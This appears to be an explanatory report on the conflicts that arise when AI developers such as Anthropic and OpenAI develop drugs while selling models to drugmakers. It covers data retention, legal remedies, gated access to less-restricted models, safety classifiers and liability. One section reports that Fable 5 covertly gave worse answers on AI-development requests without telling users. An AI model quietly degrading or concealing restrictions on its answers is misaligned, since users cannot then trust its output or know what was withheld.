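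Customers can waive these protections. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe an optional programme in which customers let Anthropic use their data in connection with its "products and services", including to train models. The terms do not specify whether a drug would count as a product.

Personal accounts are a bigger risk to confidentiality. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms, quotes Anthropic's consumer terms as allowing the company to use people's material "to develop other products and services". That includes training models. Users can opt out, but Anthropic may still train on their feedback and on material flagged for safety review. If a scientist pastes a sequence into a personal account, the employer's contract doesn't protect it.

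### The 30-day rule

Some companies had negotiated a stronger arrangement, zero data retention, under which the supplier does not store prompts and answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew this option for its new and most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform because some misuse shows up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one works. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode existing agreements and customers could not opt out.

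By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. This matters more to drug companies than to most customers because the systems screen for biological weapons, among other things, and legitimate research on a toxin is more likely to be flagged than insurance work.

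In its June announcement, Anthropic promised not to use the stored data to train new Claude models "or for any non-safety-related purpose", a restriction that clearly covers designing a competing drug. The announcement is quoted in a forum discussion started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

Many customers objected to the data retention requirement anyway. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, health care providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue" (Constellation Research, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*). *Anthropic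 Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) later listed the requirement among several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

Anthropic changed course less than three months after the 30-day rule took effect, when it launched Fable 5.1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for misuse and sends any alert to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read the data. The company denied that the rule had ever been a way to get training data.

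However, Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that storage for at least 30 days is still the default after Fable 5.1, including for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list on 9 November. Eligible customers can have zero retention for their own internal applications while they wait for the new system, which Anthropic is phasing in, but Anthropic can withdraw this temporary arrangement. Two drug companies using the same model may therefore have quite different protection.

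Storing data with the customer also doesn't make it unreadable, because the monitoring software has to decrypt it to scan it. OpenAI announced a similar system in August. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had published an independent audit of its system's design.

The reversal shows that customers have some power over their suppliers. But they could object to the 30-day rule because Anthropic had published it, and they can't object to a use of their data that they don't know about.

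### What the law adds

A drug company that discovered misuse could claim for breach of contract, but Anthropic's standard terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that had paid $100,000 could recover no more than that, even if it had lost a billion-dollar drug. Large drug companies can presumably negotiate better terms. The cap may not cover deliberate misuse, since it applies only as far as the law permits. California law governs the contracts of American customers, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, although it can still limit them for an ordinary breach. Most disputes go to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers might never hear of the case.

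Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This can include a drug target or the knowledge that an approach fails. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can order a company that knowingly uses such a secret in breach of a duty of confidence to stop and to pay damages. If the company acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice the amount of those damages. Independent discovery is legal, so the drug company would need evidence of how the developer got its idea, and most of that evidence would be on the developer's computers. The drug company's case would be weaker still if it had let staff put the secret into personal accounts.

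An inventor can lose the right to a patent by making the invention public before filing, but sending a molecule to a supplier that has a duty of confidence does not make it public. A personal account is riskier, because under European practice telling even one person who has no duty of secrecy can count as publication. Whether this extends to a prompt that only a computer reads is an open question. If a supplier filed for a patent on a customer's invention, the customer could challenge it in the United States by showing that it had the idea first and had communicated it to the supplier. Old prompts would be good evidence, so a customer whose supplier retains no prompts would need to keep its own copies.

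Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law, bars anyone from being a director or senior officer of two competing companies above a certain size. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined Anthropic's board in April 2026. BioSpace's *Novartis CEO joins Anthropic board, embedding AI in the heart of biopharma* reports that he was chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Both companies now develop drugs, and their fields are fairly close. Anthropic works on rare muscle diseases, and Novartis sells a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy.

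Even so, the seat is probably lawful. Section 8 measures competition by sales and exempts small overlaps, such as those in which either company's competing sales are below about $5 million a year or 2% of its total sales. Anthropic sells no drugs, so its competing sales are zero and could stay at zero for many years, unless it earns money from a drug sooner, for example by licensing one.

The law also does not address a worry that other drug companies might have, which is that a competitor could learn about their business through Anthropic's board. Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie are Anthropic's customers and compete with Novartis, whose chief executive is an Anthropic director. A director would not normally see a customer's prompts, but might hear that a drug company had tripled its spending or was negotiating a research partnership. Directors have a duty to keep such information confidential,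 and can leave the room when it is discussed. Leaving the room becomes impractical as the overlap between the companies grows. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 because Google had entered so many of Apple's markets that he would have had to miss large parts of its meetings.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A dispute in mathematics shows how hard it is to establish what a supplier has done with a customer's data. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. On 15 August 2026, they solved a version of the problem for the related Euler equations, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster had been putting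 drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that also used a smooth force. Buckmaster said that almost nobody else he knew of was taking this approach.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that two famous problems had been solved, and it set its agents to work on all the open ones. They had a proof four days later. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though this was unlikely.

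The next evening OpenAI gave *The New York Times* a stronger statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. OpenAI said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

The two statements are compatible because the second covers only the last two months of the pair's roughly year-long project. Their breakthrough came in August, so if the second statement is true, OpenAI's system learned nothing from the most valuable drafts. The results also differ, since OpenAI's Euler proof involves no outside force. But outsiders can't check what went into OpenAI's training data. It is also unclear whether Buckmaster had a business or personal account, which may determine whether OpenAI was allowed to train on his drafts. He said he did not know whether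 OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone, and he called for an independent investigation.

The undisputed part of this case is also relevant to drug companies. OpenAI says it started work on the problem because of a rumour. It needed to know only that someone had probably solved the problem, not how, and it eventually put about 10,000 agents on it. A developer that heard that a rival's drug target worked could likewise commit its own scientists without taking any of the rival's files, although the laboratory work would take much longer than 88 hours.

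### Distrust and defences

Customers were uneasy before this dispute. Semafor reports that someone at an investors' event asked Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of health care, why companies should trust it not to steal their business. Mohiuddin called it a fair question. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told Semafor that companies have to send their intellectual property to "somebody who might be trying to replace you". He also said he wasn't scared of Anthropic and was loving Fable 5.

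Rieger reports harsher criticism from two people with interests in Anthropic's competitors. Palantir's Alex Karp suggested companies might be paying Anthropic twice, once in fees and once in data, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned customers against letting "the fox into the henhouse". Joseph Perla, chief executive of the software company TrustedRouter, said that all the labs read people's chats and copy their ideas every day. His company sells software that works with OpenAI's, and the Smithsonian article gives no evidence for his claim.

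Mohiuddin answered that Claude Code had not put the coding companies Replit and Cursor out of business, and that Anthropic was not trying to replace whole markets. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. Neither statement covers what Anthropic's drug scientists can see, so customers have to rely on the confidentiality clause for that.

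None of these critics has named a drug company whose data an AI developer misused, and no such case appears to be public. This is only mildly reassuring, because the drug programmes are new and a company whose data was misused might never find out. Amazon's treatment of its sellers' data, by contrast, has been the subject of antitrust cases.

The safest defence is to keep the most sensitive work in-house. GSK, for instance, has its own AI group, which builds models with the company's genetic and biological data. Most companies could not build a general-purpose model as good as Claude, but they could run an open-weight model in-house to choose drug targets and buy access to Claude for manufacturing documents, which reveal less about future drugs.

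Drug companies can also pool what they know without showing it to one another. In federated learning, each company trains a copy of a shared model on its own computers and sends out only the changes to the model, which a coordinator combines. Ten drug companies, including GSK and Novartis, tried this between 2019 and 2022 in a project called MELLODDY. The shared model made modestly better predictions than models each company had trained alone. Moran's *Pharma pools structural data to boost power of AI in drug discovery* reported in October 2025 that drug companies were again giving a shared model access to unpublished data, this time on molecular structures. The changes a company sends out can still leak some information about its data, so such projects need further protection.

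Hamamoto (2026), in *Hand Your Proprietary Data to AI and Your "Moat" Disappears*, writes that a large drug company refused Anthropic's request for its proprietary data, but this is a company blog post that does not name the drugmaker. Such a refusal keeps a company from giving a developer data from its old experiments, but does not affect the prompts that its scientists may be sending to Claude every day.

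## Can a developer give its own drug teams better models than it sells?

A developer can favour its own drug scientists by giving them better tools, even if it never looks at a customer's data. It decides when to release each model, which requests the model will answer, how much computing power each user gets and what customers pay.

| Method | Example in drug research | Could a customer tell? |
|---|---|---|
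| Earlier use | The developer's chemists use a model for months before its release | Only if the developer later publishes the work |
| Fewer safeguards | They get answers that the public version withholds | It can see its own blocked requests, but not who is exempt |
| More computing power | They run hundreds of chips overnight while customers hit usage limits | It knows only its own limits |
| Lower internal prices | They pay only what it costs to run the model | It knows only its own price |
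| Custom training | They have a private version trained on the developer's laboratory results | No, unless the developer describes it |
| Contract terms | Customers may not build competing products | Yes, by reading the contract |

Some early access is unavoidable, because someone has to test a model before its release, and a developer with a drug team will naturally ask that team to try it. It is also hard to call a developer unfair for training a private model on its own experiments, since GSK does the same. Customers have more reason to complain if the head start is long, or if the developer withholds something it could safely have sold them.

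Internal prices probably matter least. If a company spent $50 million on AI while developing one drug, that would be under 2% of the $2.67 billion that Deloitte gives as the average cost of developing a drug, so doubling the price of AI would add little to the total. Being late with a patent could cost far more.

### How Claude's biology safeguards work

Safeguards are the most important item in the table for drug companies because different users already get the same model with different safeguards. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to selected users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 would go to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, who did not need it to design drugs.

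Fable 5 works with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for signs of misuse. When a classifier detected a biology or chemistry request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this would happen to most requests in those fields, including harmless ones, because it had chosen broad safeguards to release the model sooner. It also said fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the safeguards. That average includes users such as programmers and lawyers, so the older model could still have answered most of a medicinal chemist's requests.

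Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health questions, teaching material and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for drug development.

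Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users of the Claude apps get a notice when these fallbacks happen, and that a label shows which model answered. The classifiers also scan files, search results and Claude's memory, so a toxicology report in an attached folder can trigger a fallback even if the question is about something else. Companies that connect their own software to Claude have to set up the fallback themselves, or they get a refusal, which Anthropic may still charge for.

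*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, adds that the refusal arrives as a technically successful response. So a program that checks only for errors could miss it. The guide recommends recording which model answered each request and when.

### Who gets the unrestricted versions?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes, which give vetted customers a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, that others cannot use. Anthropic set up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and said on 27 August that it had enrolled the first participants. Mythos 5.1 came out a few days later. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that only US organisations could use the model at release, although the company was working with the government to admit more American and foreign partners.

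By November, life scientists could apply to use the newest version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic must first approve their organisation. The model costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to it and $40 per million that it writes.

OpenAI has restricted access to GPT-Rosalind since launching it in April 2026. *OpenAI is launching a specialized AI model for drug discovery* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that qualified US companies could use it through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or their own software. Amgen and Moderna were among the first users. To qualify, an organisation had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit and have controls over who used the model. OpenAI monitors use for signs of biological weapons work. During the preview, using GPT-Rosalind did not count against a customer's paid allowance.

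OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar scheme for less restricted versions of the company's other services. The scheme is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access. A small biotech without a safety department may find it harder to qualify than Amgen would, even if both are equally trustworthy.

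### What Anthropic did with its own models

Anthropic's scientists were already using Mythos 5 to design proteins when the company announced the model. In the announcement, which also explained the restrictions on biology, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of its drug design work about ten times faster. Nine of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates, which Anthropic was investigating further. The targets included proteins involved in muscle disease, which is also the field of Mithril, the company Anthropic bought the following month.

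News that the first outside life scientists had joined the access programme came 11 weeks after this announcement. The speed-up applied only to parts of the design work. If those parts really went ten times as fast, 11 weeks would be enough for about two years of such work at the old speed, but experiments in cells and mice still take as long as before. Drug companies also had Opus 4.8 during those weeks, so the developer's advantage depended on how much better the restricted models were.

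The best evidence is in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Anthropic asked two models, the publicly available Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the restricted predecessor of Mythos 5, to design small proteins that would attach to chosen targets. Each model had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, enough to run about 260 chips continuously. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins. As The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes, Anthropic reported the results itself but released its prompts and data, so others can check them.

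In this test, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs attached to their targets, compared with 22.6% of Opus 4.8's. A drug company using Opus would have needed to make about 18% more designs to get the same number of successes, which is tolerable when each design is cheap to test. Opus 4.8 also succeeded against TNFα, the inflammation protein that the arthritis drug Humira blocks, where Mythos Preview failed. Mythos Preview's success rate rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, but Anthropic did not run Opus 4.8 this way on most of the targets.

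The gap may have widened in September, when Anthropic reported a success rate of nearly 50% for Mythos 5.1 on 12 targets. It then narrowed again. In protein design test results that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2, that model scored 85.1%, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, and Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 82.6% with its safeguards turned off. Ordinary customers get Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, so the safeguards may now limit them more than the difference between the models does.

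These success rates also indicate how hard it would be to catch a developer quietly selling a weaker model. If a drug company suspected that its model's success rate had dropped from 26.7% to 22.6%, it would need to test about 1,700 designs from each version in the laboratory, compared with 1,320 in Anthropic's entire campaign, to have an 80% chance of confirming the drop at the usual standard of statistical significance. Testing the model on questions with known answers would be cheaper, but a developer could weaken it on new drug targets without affecting its performance on those questions.

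Computing power is easier for a drug company to match. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, 12,500 hours on H100 chips cost $37,500. A large drug company can afford that many times over. However, renting chips does not help a customer that has reached a limit on its use of Claude.

Some outsiders had access to an unreleased model before Anthropic announced the first participants in its programme. *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026) describes how the staff of an investment research firm worked with Anthropic's internal research model for three months. On 11 August, at Anthropic's offices, they asked Claude to design a set of proteins, which it did overnight using more than 300 chips at once. By contrast, Anthropic tells academics in its free-credit programme that they cannot have non-public or experimental models. The firm was writing about drug companies, not competing with them,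 but Anthropic evidently gives some people access by private arrangement, and a drug company that isn't offered it will not know whether a rival was.

### The safety case, and who applies it

The argument for restricting these models is that the same knowledge can help people make both medicines and weapons. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood pressure drug developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A person planning an attack could describe the work in the same terms as a legitimate scientist, and a classifier that has only the request to go on may be unable to tell the two apart.

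Anthropic also has experimental evidence that its models are good at relevant tasks. It found that its Mythos-class models were better than specialist protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although it had not trained them for this. Anthropic noted that shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, so the result does not show that the models could design a dangerous virus. Even if the evidence is incomplete, there is good reason for caution, because the possible harm is catastrophic and the company says its other assessments found that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant help.

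Another reason to think the safety concern is genuine is that OpenAI, which has no drug programme of its own to protect, restricts its biology model in a similar way. Anthropic's restrictions also cost it sales, because drug companies would presumably pay to use Fable 5 for molecular design. In June, Anthropic's drug programmes were too small to make up for much lost business.

Even a justified restriction can give the company that imposes it an advantage. Anthropic decides which drug companies may use Mythos, and some of them may work on the same diseases as Anthropic. It could approve a direct rival three months later than everyone else and truthfully say that safety checks take time. The rival would find it hard to learn whether others had waited less. IntuitionLabs says Anthropic has described its vetting process only in general terms.

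Anthropic could argue that its own scientists are a smaller risk than outsiders because it knows who they are and can monitor everything they do. This would justify giving them the model first while Anthropic built a system for checking others. It is a weaker reason for keeping out a company such as Bristol Myers Squibb, which regulators already inspect and Anthropic has worked with for months. Fear of bioweapons becomes a less convincing explanation the longer an established company has to wait.

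The US government has a part in the programme, so Anthropic does not run it entirely alone. However, the government is probably concerned mainly with weapons and foreign rivals, and an official satisfied that a drug company is safe may not ask why it had to wait. Starting with US organisations also put European and Asian drugmakers at a disadvantage, regardless of their safety records.

### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

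Google DeepMind gave a more openly commercial reason for restricting AlphaFold 3. Unlike AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs and described it in *Nature* in May 2024. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at DeepMind, said at the time that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery.

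DeepMind published the paper without the code and offered a free website for non-commercial research, at first limited to ten predictions a day. Users could choose only from a short list of common small molecules, so they could not test a new drug candidate. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that *Nature* had published a result others could not properly check. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the trained model, but companies other than Isomorphic still could not use it to develop drugs. Isomorphic had been using the system since at least October 2023, when it and DeepMind published early results.

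Competitors had substitutes for AlphaFold 3 within months. Chai Discovery, a start-up with OpenAI among its investors, released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the *Nature* paper. Drug companies could use it for free through a website. Chai reported that the model placed drug-like molecules correctly 77% of the time on a standard test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. In November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which anyone could download, change and use commercially.

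The substitutes were good, but probably not quite as good as these first results implied. In FoldBench, a later academic comparison, AlphaFold 3 placed small molecules correctly about 65% of the time, compared with about 55% for Boltz-1 and about 51% for Chai-1. All of these models do considerably worse on molecules unlike those in their training data, a serious limitation for anyone looking for a new kind of drug. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also estimates how strongly a molecule will bind, which AlphaFold 3 does not do.

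DeepMind's restriction therefore protected Isomorphic from close substitutes for four to six months after publication, or about a year from the first public sign that Isomorphic was using the system. A year is short compared with the time needed to develop a drug, but long enough to file patents on many molecules. While competitors were catching up, Isomorphic was already replacing the model. In February 2026 it described a new drug design system that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how drugs bind to proteins. It did not release the system or the details needed to copy it.

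Researchers could copy AlphaFold 3 quickly because DeepMind had published the method in detail and most of the training data came from a public database. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the methods behind their best models in comparable detail, and those models cost far more to train. Even so, open-weight models are only months behind, so a restriction on one general-purpose model may not last much longer than DeepMind's did. A safety restriction applies to a subject rather than a single model, so Anthropic can impose it on each new model for as long as it regards molecular design as dangerous. Customers outside the access programme may then never catch up with those inside it.

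### Conduct in coding and design

AI developers have competed with software companies for longer than with drug companies. In the clearest case of a customer losing access, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, with less than five days' notice. Windsurf makes a coding assistant, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers it expected to work with for a long time.

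Both explanations may be true, but the planned sale to OpenAI seems to have mattered more. It fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf got Claude back. A change of owner would hardly have ended a shortage of computing power. A supplier may likewise react to a drug company's owners and partners as well as to its products. A biotech that depended on Claude could have a similar problem if it agreed to a takeover by OpenAI or Isomorphic.

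Cursor has kept its access to Claude but is at a disadvantage on price. It pays for Claude by usage, while Anthropic has sold Claude Code through flat monthly subscriptions that let heavy users consume far more than the same money would buy at usage-based rates. Economists call it a margin squeeze when a supplier charges so much for an input, compared with its own finished product, that an equally efficient rival cannot make a profit. Anthropic's subscriptions may simply be a discount to win users, and light users subsidise heavy ones. Kaplan rejected the idea that the two companies were competitors and said he expected to work with Cursor for a long time. Price is a more serious problem for Cursor than it would be for a drugmaker because the model is one of Cursor's largest costs.

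Figma left the Claude Design partnership after Anthropic turned the product into a rival shortly before its launch. The Decoder reports that Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, left Figma's board, and that Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". Anthropic presented Claude Design as a complement to existing design tools, and users can move their work from it into Canva, but this does not explain why Figma learned so late what the product would do. Drug companies in Anthropic's research partnerships might reasonably ask for earlier warning of its plans.

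The case most relevant to hidden self-preferencing is the launch of Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* describes how the model gave worse answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI, and Anthropic did not tell the users affected. In the launch announcement, Anthropic had promised to tell users when a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model went to an older one, but it made no such promise about AI development. According to The Decoder, the official reason for the worse answers was to stop foreign adversaries and rival laboratories from using Claude to improve their own technology. Some developers suspected that Anthropic also wanted to keep the best technology for its own products.

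After public criticism within days of the launch, Anthropic agreed to notify users. It now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks, such as designing specialised chips, among the requests that visibly switch to an Opus model. Preventing rivals from copying dangerous capabilities is a legitimate aim, but hiding the restriction meant customers could not tell a poor answer from a deliberately weakened one. Nobody has shown that Anthropic or any other developer has secretly weakened answers for drug researchers. But the episode shows that a developer can do so, and that at least one was willing to in a field where it competed with its customers.

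### Could a non-compete clause reach a customer's drug?

Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing products could, read literally, cover a customer's drug, because the ban introduces its examples with "including", which usually means the list is incomplete. A court would probably reject that reading. Anthropic advertises Claude for drug development and sells it to most large drug companies, which would make little sense if developing drugs with it broke the contract. Anthropic also has no drug on the market for a customer's drug to compete with, although this could change.

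The clause is a greater risk for drug companies that write software. If one of them used Claude to build an AI research assistant and sold it to other laboratories, the product would compete with Claude Science. Selling such products is the main business of specialist AI companies. Anthropic has enforced its terms before. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken the terms, but it said it would still allow OpenAI to use Claude for safety tests and comparisons between models.

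OpenAI's clause is narrower and forbids using its models' output to develop competing AI models. A medicine is not an AI model, so OpenAI could not use the clause against a customer's drug. It might be able to use the clause against a drug company that trained its own molecule-designing model on answers from GPT-Rosalind. AlphaFold 3's terms are the strictest and forbid any commercial use, including research on behalf of a company. A drugmaker that used the model to find a medicine would breach them even if Isomorphic was not working on the same disease.

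## Who is liable when a drug developed with a rival's model does harm?

An AI model's mistake can lead to a patient's injury, and by then the company that sold the model may be developing a competing drug. The duties of companies that run drug trials are well settled. But no court appears to have decided a case like this, so the AI supplier's legal position mostly has to be inferred from cases about other products.

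Suppose a small biotech company pays an AI developer $2 million a year for a model and uses it to review its laboratory data and the scientific literature on a new arthritis drug. The model rates the risk of liver damage as low but fails to identify that the body breaks the drug down into a compound very similar to a known liver poison. Partly because of this answer, the company skips an optional animal study. In the first trial, six of 40 participants suffer serious liver damage. The developer has its own arthritis programme, and its chemists noticed the same flaw in the model three months before the trial began.

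Parts of this story are close to normal practice. Since 2022, American law has let companies use computer models in place of some animal tests. Axiom, which builds AI to predict drug toxicity, says in a testimonial in Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams* that Claude Code writes many of its software changes. A mistake could therefore pass through both Anthropic and Axiom before it reached a drugmaker.

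### The sponsor answers to the regulator

In the United States, eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* defines the sponsor of a clinical trial as the person or company that takes responsibility for the trial and initiates it. Here the sponsor is the biotech company. Before the trial, it must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its toxicity studies and explain why it considers the trial reasonably safe. The trial can start 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or stop it. The FDA may impose a hold if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk.

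Once the trial is under way, the sponsor must promptly review all the safety information it receives, including unpublished papers. It has 15 days to tell the FDA and the trial's investigators of a potential serious risk, and seven days to tell the FDA of an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening. The rules mention findings from animals and test tubes but not computer predictions. A sponsor that ignored a model's prediction of liver damage would still probably breach its duty to review safety information, but the biotech company had no such prediction.

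Sponsors often pay contract research organisations to run their trials. LegalFix's *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization* sets out the rule that a sponsor can hand over any or all of its duties, but only in writing. The sponsor keeps every duty that the written transfer leaves out, and it must name the contractor in its application to the FDA. A contractor that neglects a duty it has taken on faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would.

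The rules list designing a trial, evaluating reports and preparing documents for the FDA among a contractor's typical jobs. AI models already help with such work. Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, uses Claude to compare trial plans. But an AI supplier becomes a contract research organisation only if it takes on the legal duty in writing, and AI suppliers' standard terms contain no such promise. The biotech company therefore remains responsible to the FDA.

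Even a written transfer of responsibilities may not protect a sponsor from lawsuits. Elaine Tseng, a partner at the law firm King & Spalding, told a conference that sponsors cannot transfer potential liability by delegating their responsibilities, according to FDAnews' *Sponsors’ Delegation Won’t Transfer Liability to CROs*.

### What the injured participants could claim

Only the government can enforce the FDA's rules, so the participants would sue under state law, most likely for negligence. They would have to show that the biotech company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injuries. Their consent forms could not lawfully waive that claim. If the company skipped a study because of an unchecked answer from a general-purpose model, that would be good evidence of carelessness.

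Proving the cause could be harder. In 1993, five of the 15 participants in an American trial of the hepatitis drug fialuridine died, although animal studies had given no clear warning of liver failure. If the study the biotech company skipped would also have missed the problem, skipping it did not cause the harm.

Participants harmed in a drug trial might have little choice but to sue the AI supplier as well as the drug company, because a frontier AI developer has much more money than a start-up with one failed drug. TeGenero, the small German company behind the antibody TGN1412, became insolvent within months of a 2006 London trial in which six men suffered organ failure.

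American law recognises claims against someone who carelessly gives false information that leads to physical injury, including injury to a third person whom they should have expected to be in danger. A developer that advertises its model for drug safety work would find it hard to deny that it should have expected a risk to patients. It would reply that its customer was an expert company with a legal duty to check the information. A court might divide the blame between the developer and the customer, though this is an inference.

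Product liability would help the participants more, because a manufacturer can be liable for some defects even if it was careful. But American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but accepted that aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools, could be products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about a chatbot app's design to proceed, but not claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties settled before trial. A toxicity prediction seems closer to a chart than to a book, but a developer could plausibly argue the opposite.

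The rules for component suppliers fit less well. Under a widely followed rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and causes harm. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product and this made the product defective. The model resembles a faulty laboratory instrument more than a faulty ingredient, because it is not inside the arthritis pill. However, a developer whose engineers spent months adapting the model to the customer's toxicity work would find it harder to argue that it was only a distant supplier. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed a claim against Google as an alleged component maker.

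A supplier can also lose a lot of money on lawsuits it wins. DuPont spent millions of dollars defending lawsuits over jaw implants that each contained a few cents' worth of its Teflon. Congress responded in 1998 with a law protecting suppliers of materials and parts for implants, but the law does not cover AI models used to develop drugs.

### What regulators expect of AI evidence

A court deciding whether the biotech company took reasonable care would probably look at what regulators recommend. FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes how a sponsor can show that an AI model is credible for a particular job. The sponsor defines the question and the model's role, assesses the risk, and plans the tests. The sponsor then runs them, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that job.

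The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, the risk is high because a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In another, a model checks how full each vial of a drug is. A mistake would be serious, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

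Under this method, the arthritis example is high-risk if the model's answer alone justified skipping the study. If the company also had good results from other animals and from human liver cells, the risk might be medium. The draft excludes drug discovery but covers the use of AI to reduce animal toxicity studies. It would not apply to a chemist using the model to rank 30 molecules unless the company then used the same answer to justify dropping a study.

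The FDA's draft guidance asks sponsors to specify any pre-trained model they use, including the data behind it, and to test it on data that the developer did not use in training. A company that pays to use Claude or GPT can't fully do this, because the developers do not publish their training data. The developer's own drug team could get this information from colleagues. If the FDA applied the draft strictly, a developer could find it easier than its customers to prove that the same model was reliable.

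The draft is not binding, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* still listed it as unfinished in July 2026. According to Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026), the FDA had lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer, which made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. The FDA has since begun to call AI "super intelligence" under an executive order (FDA, 2026), but the new term does not change the sponsor's duties.

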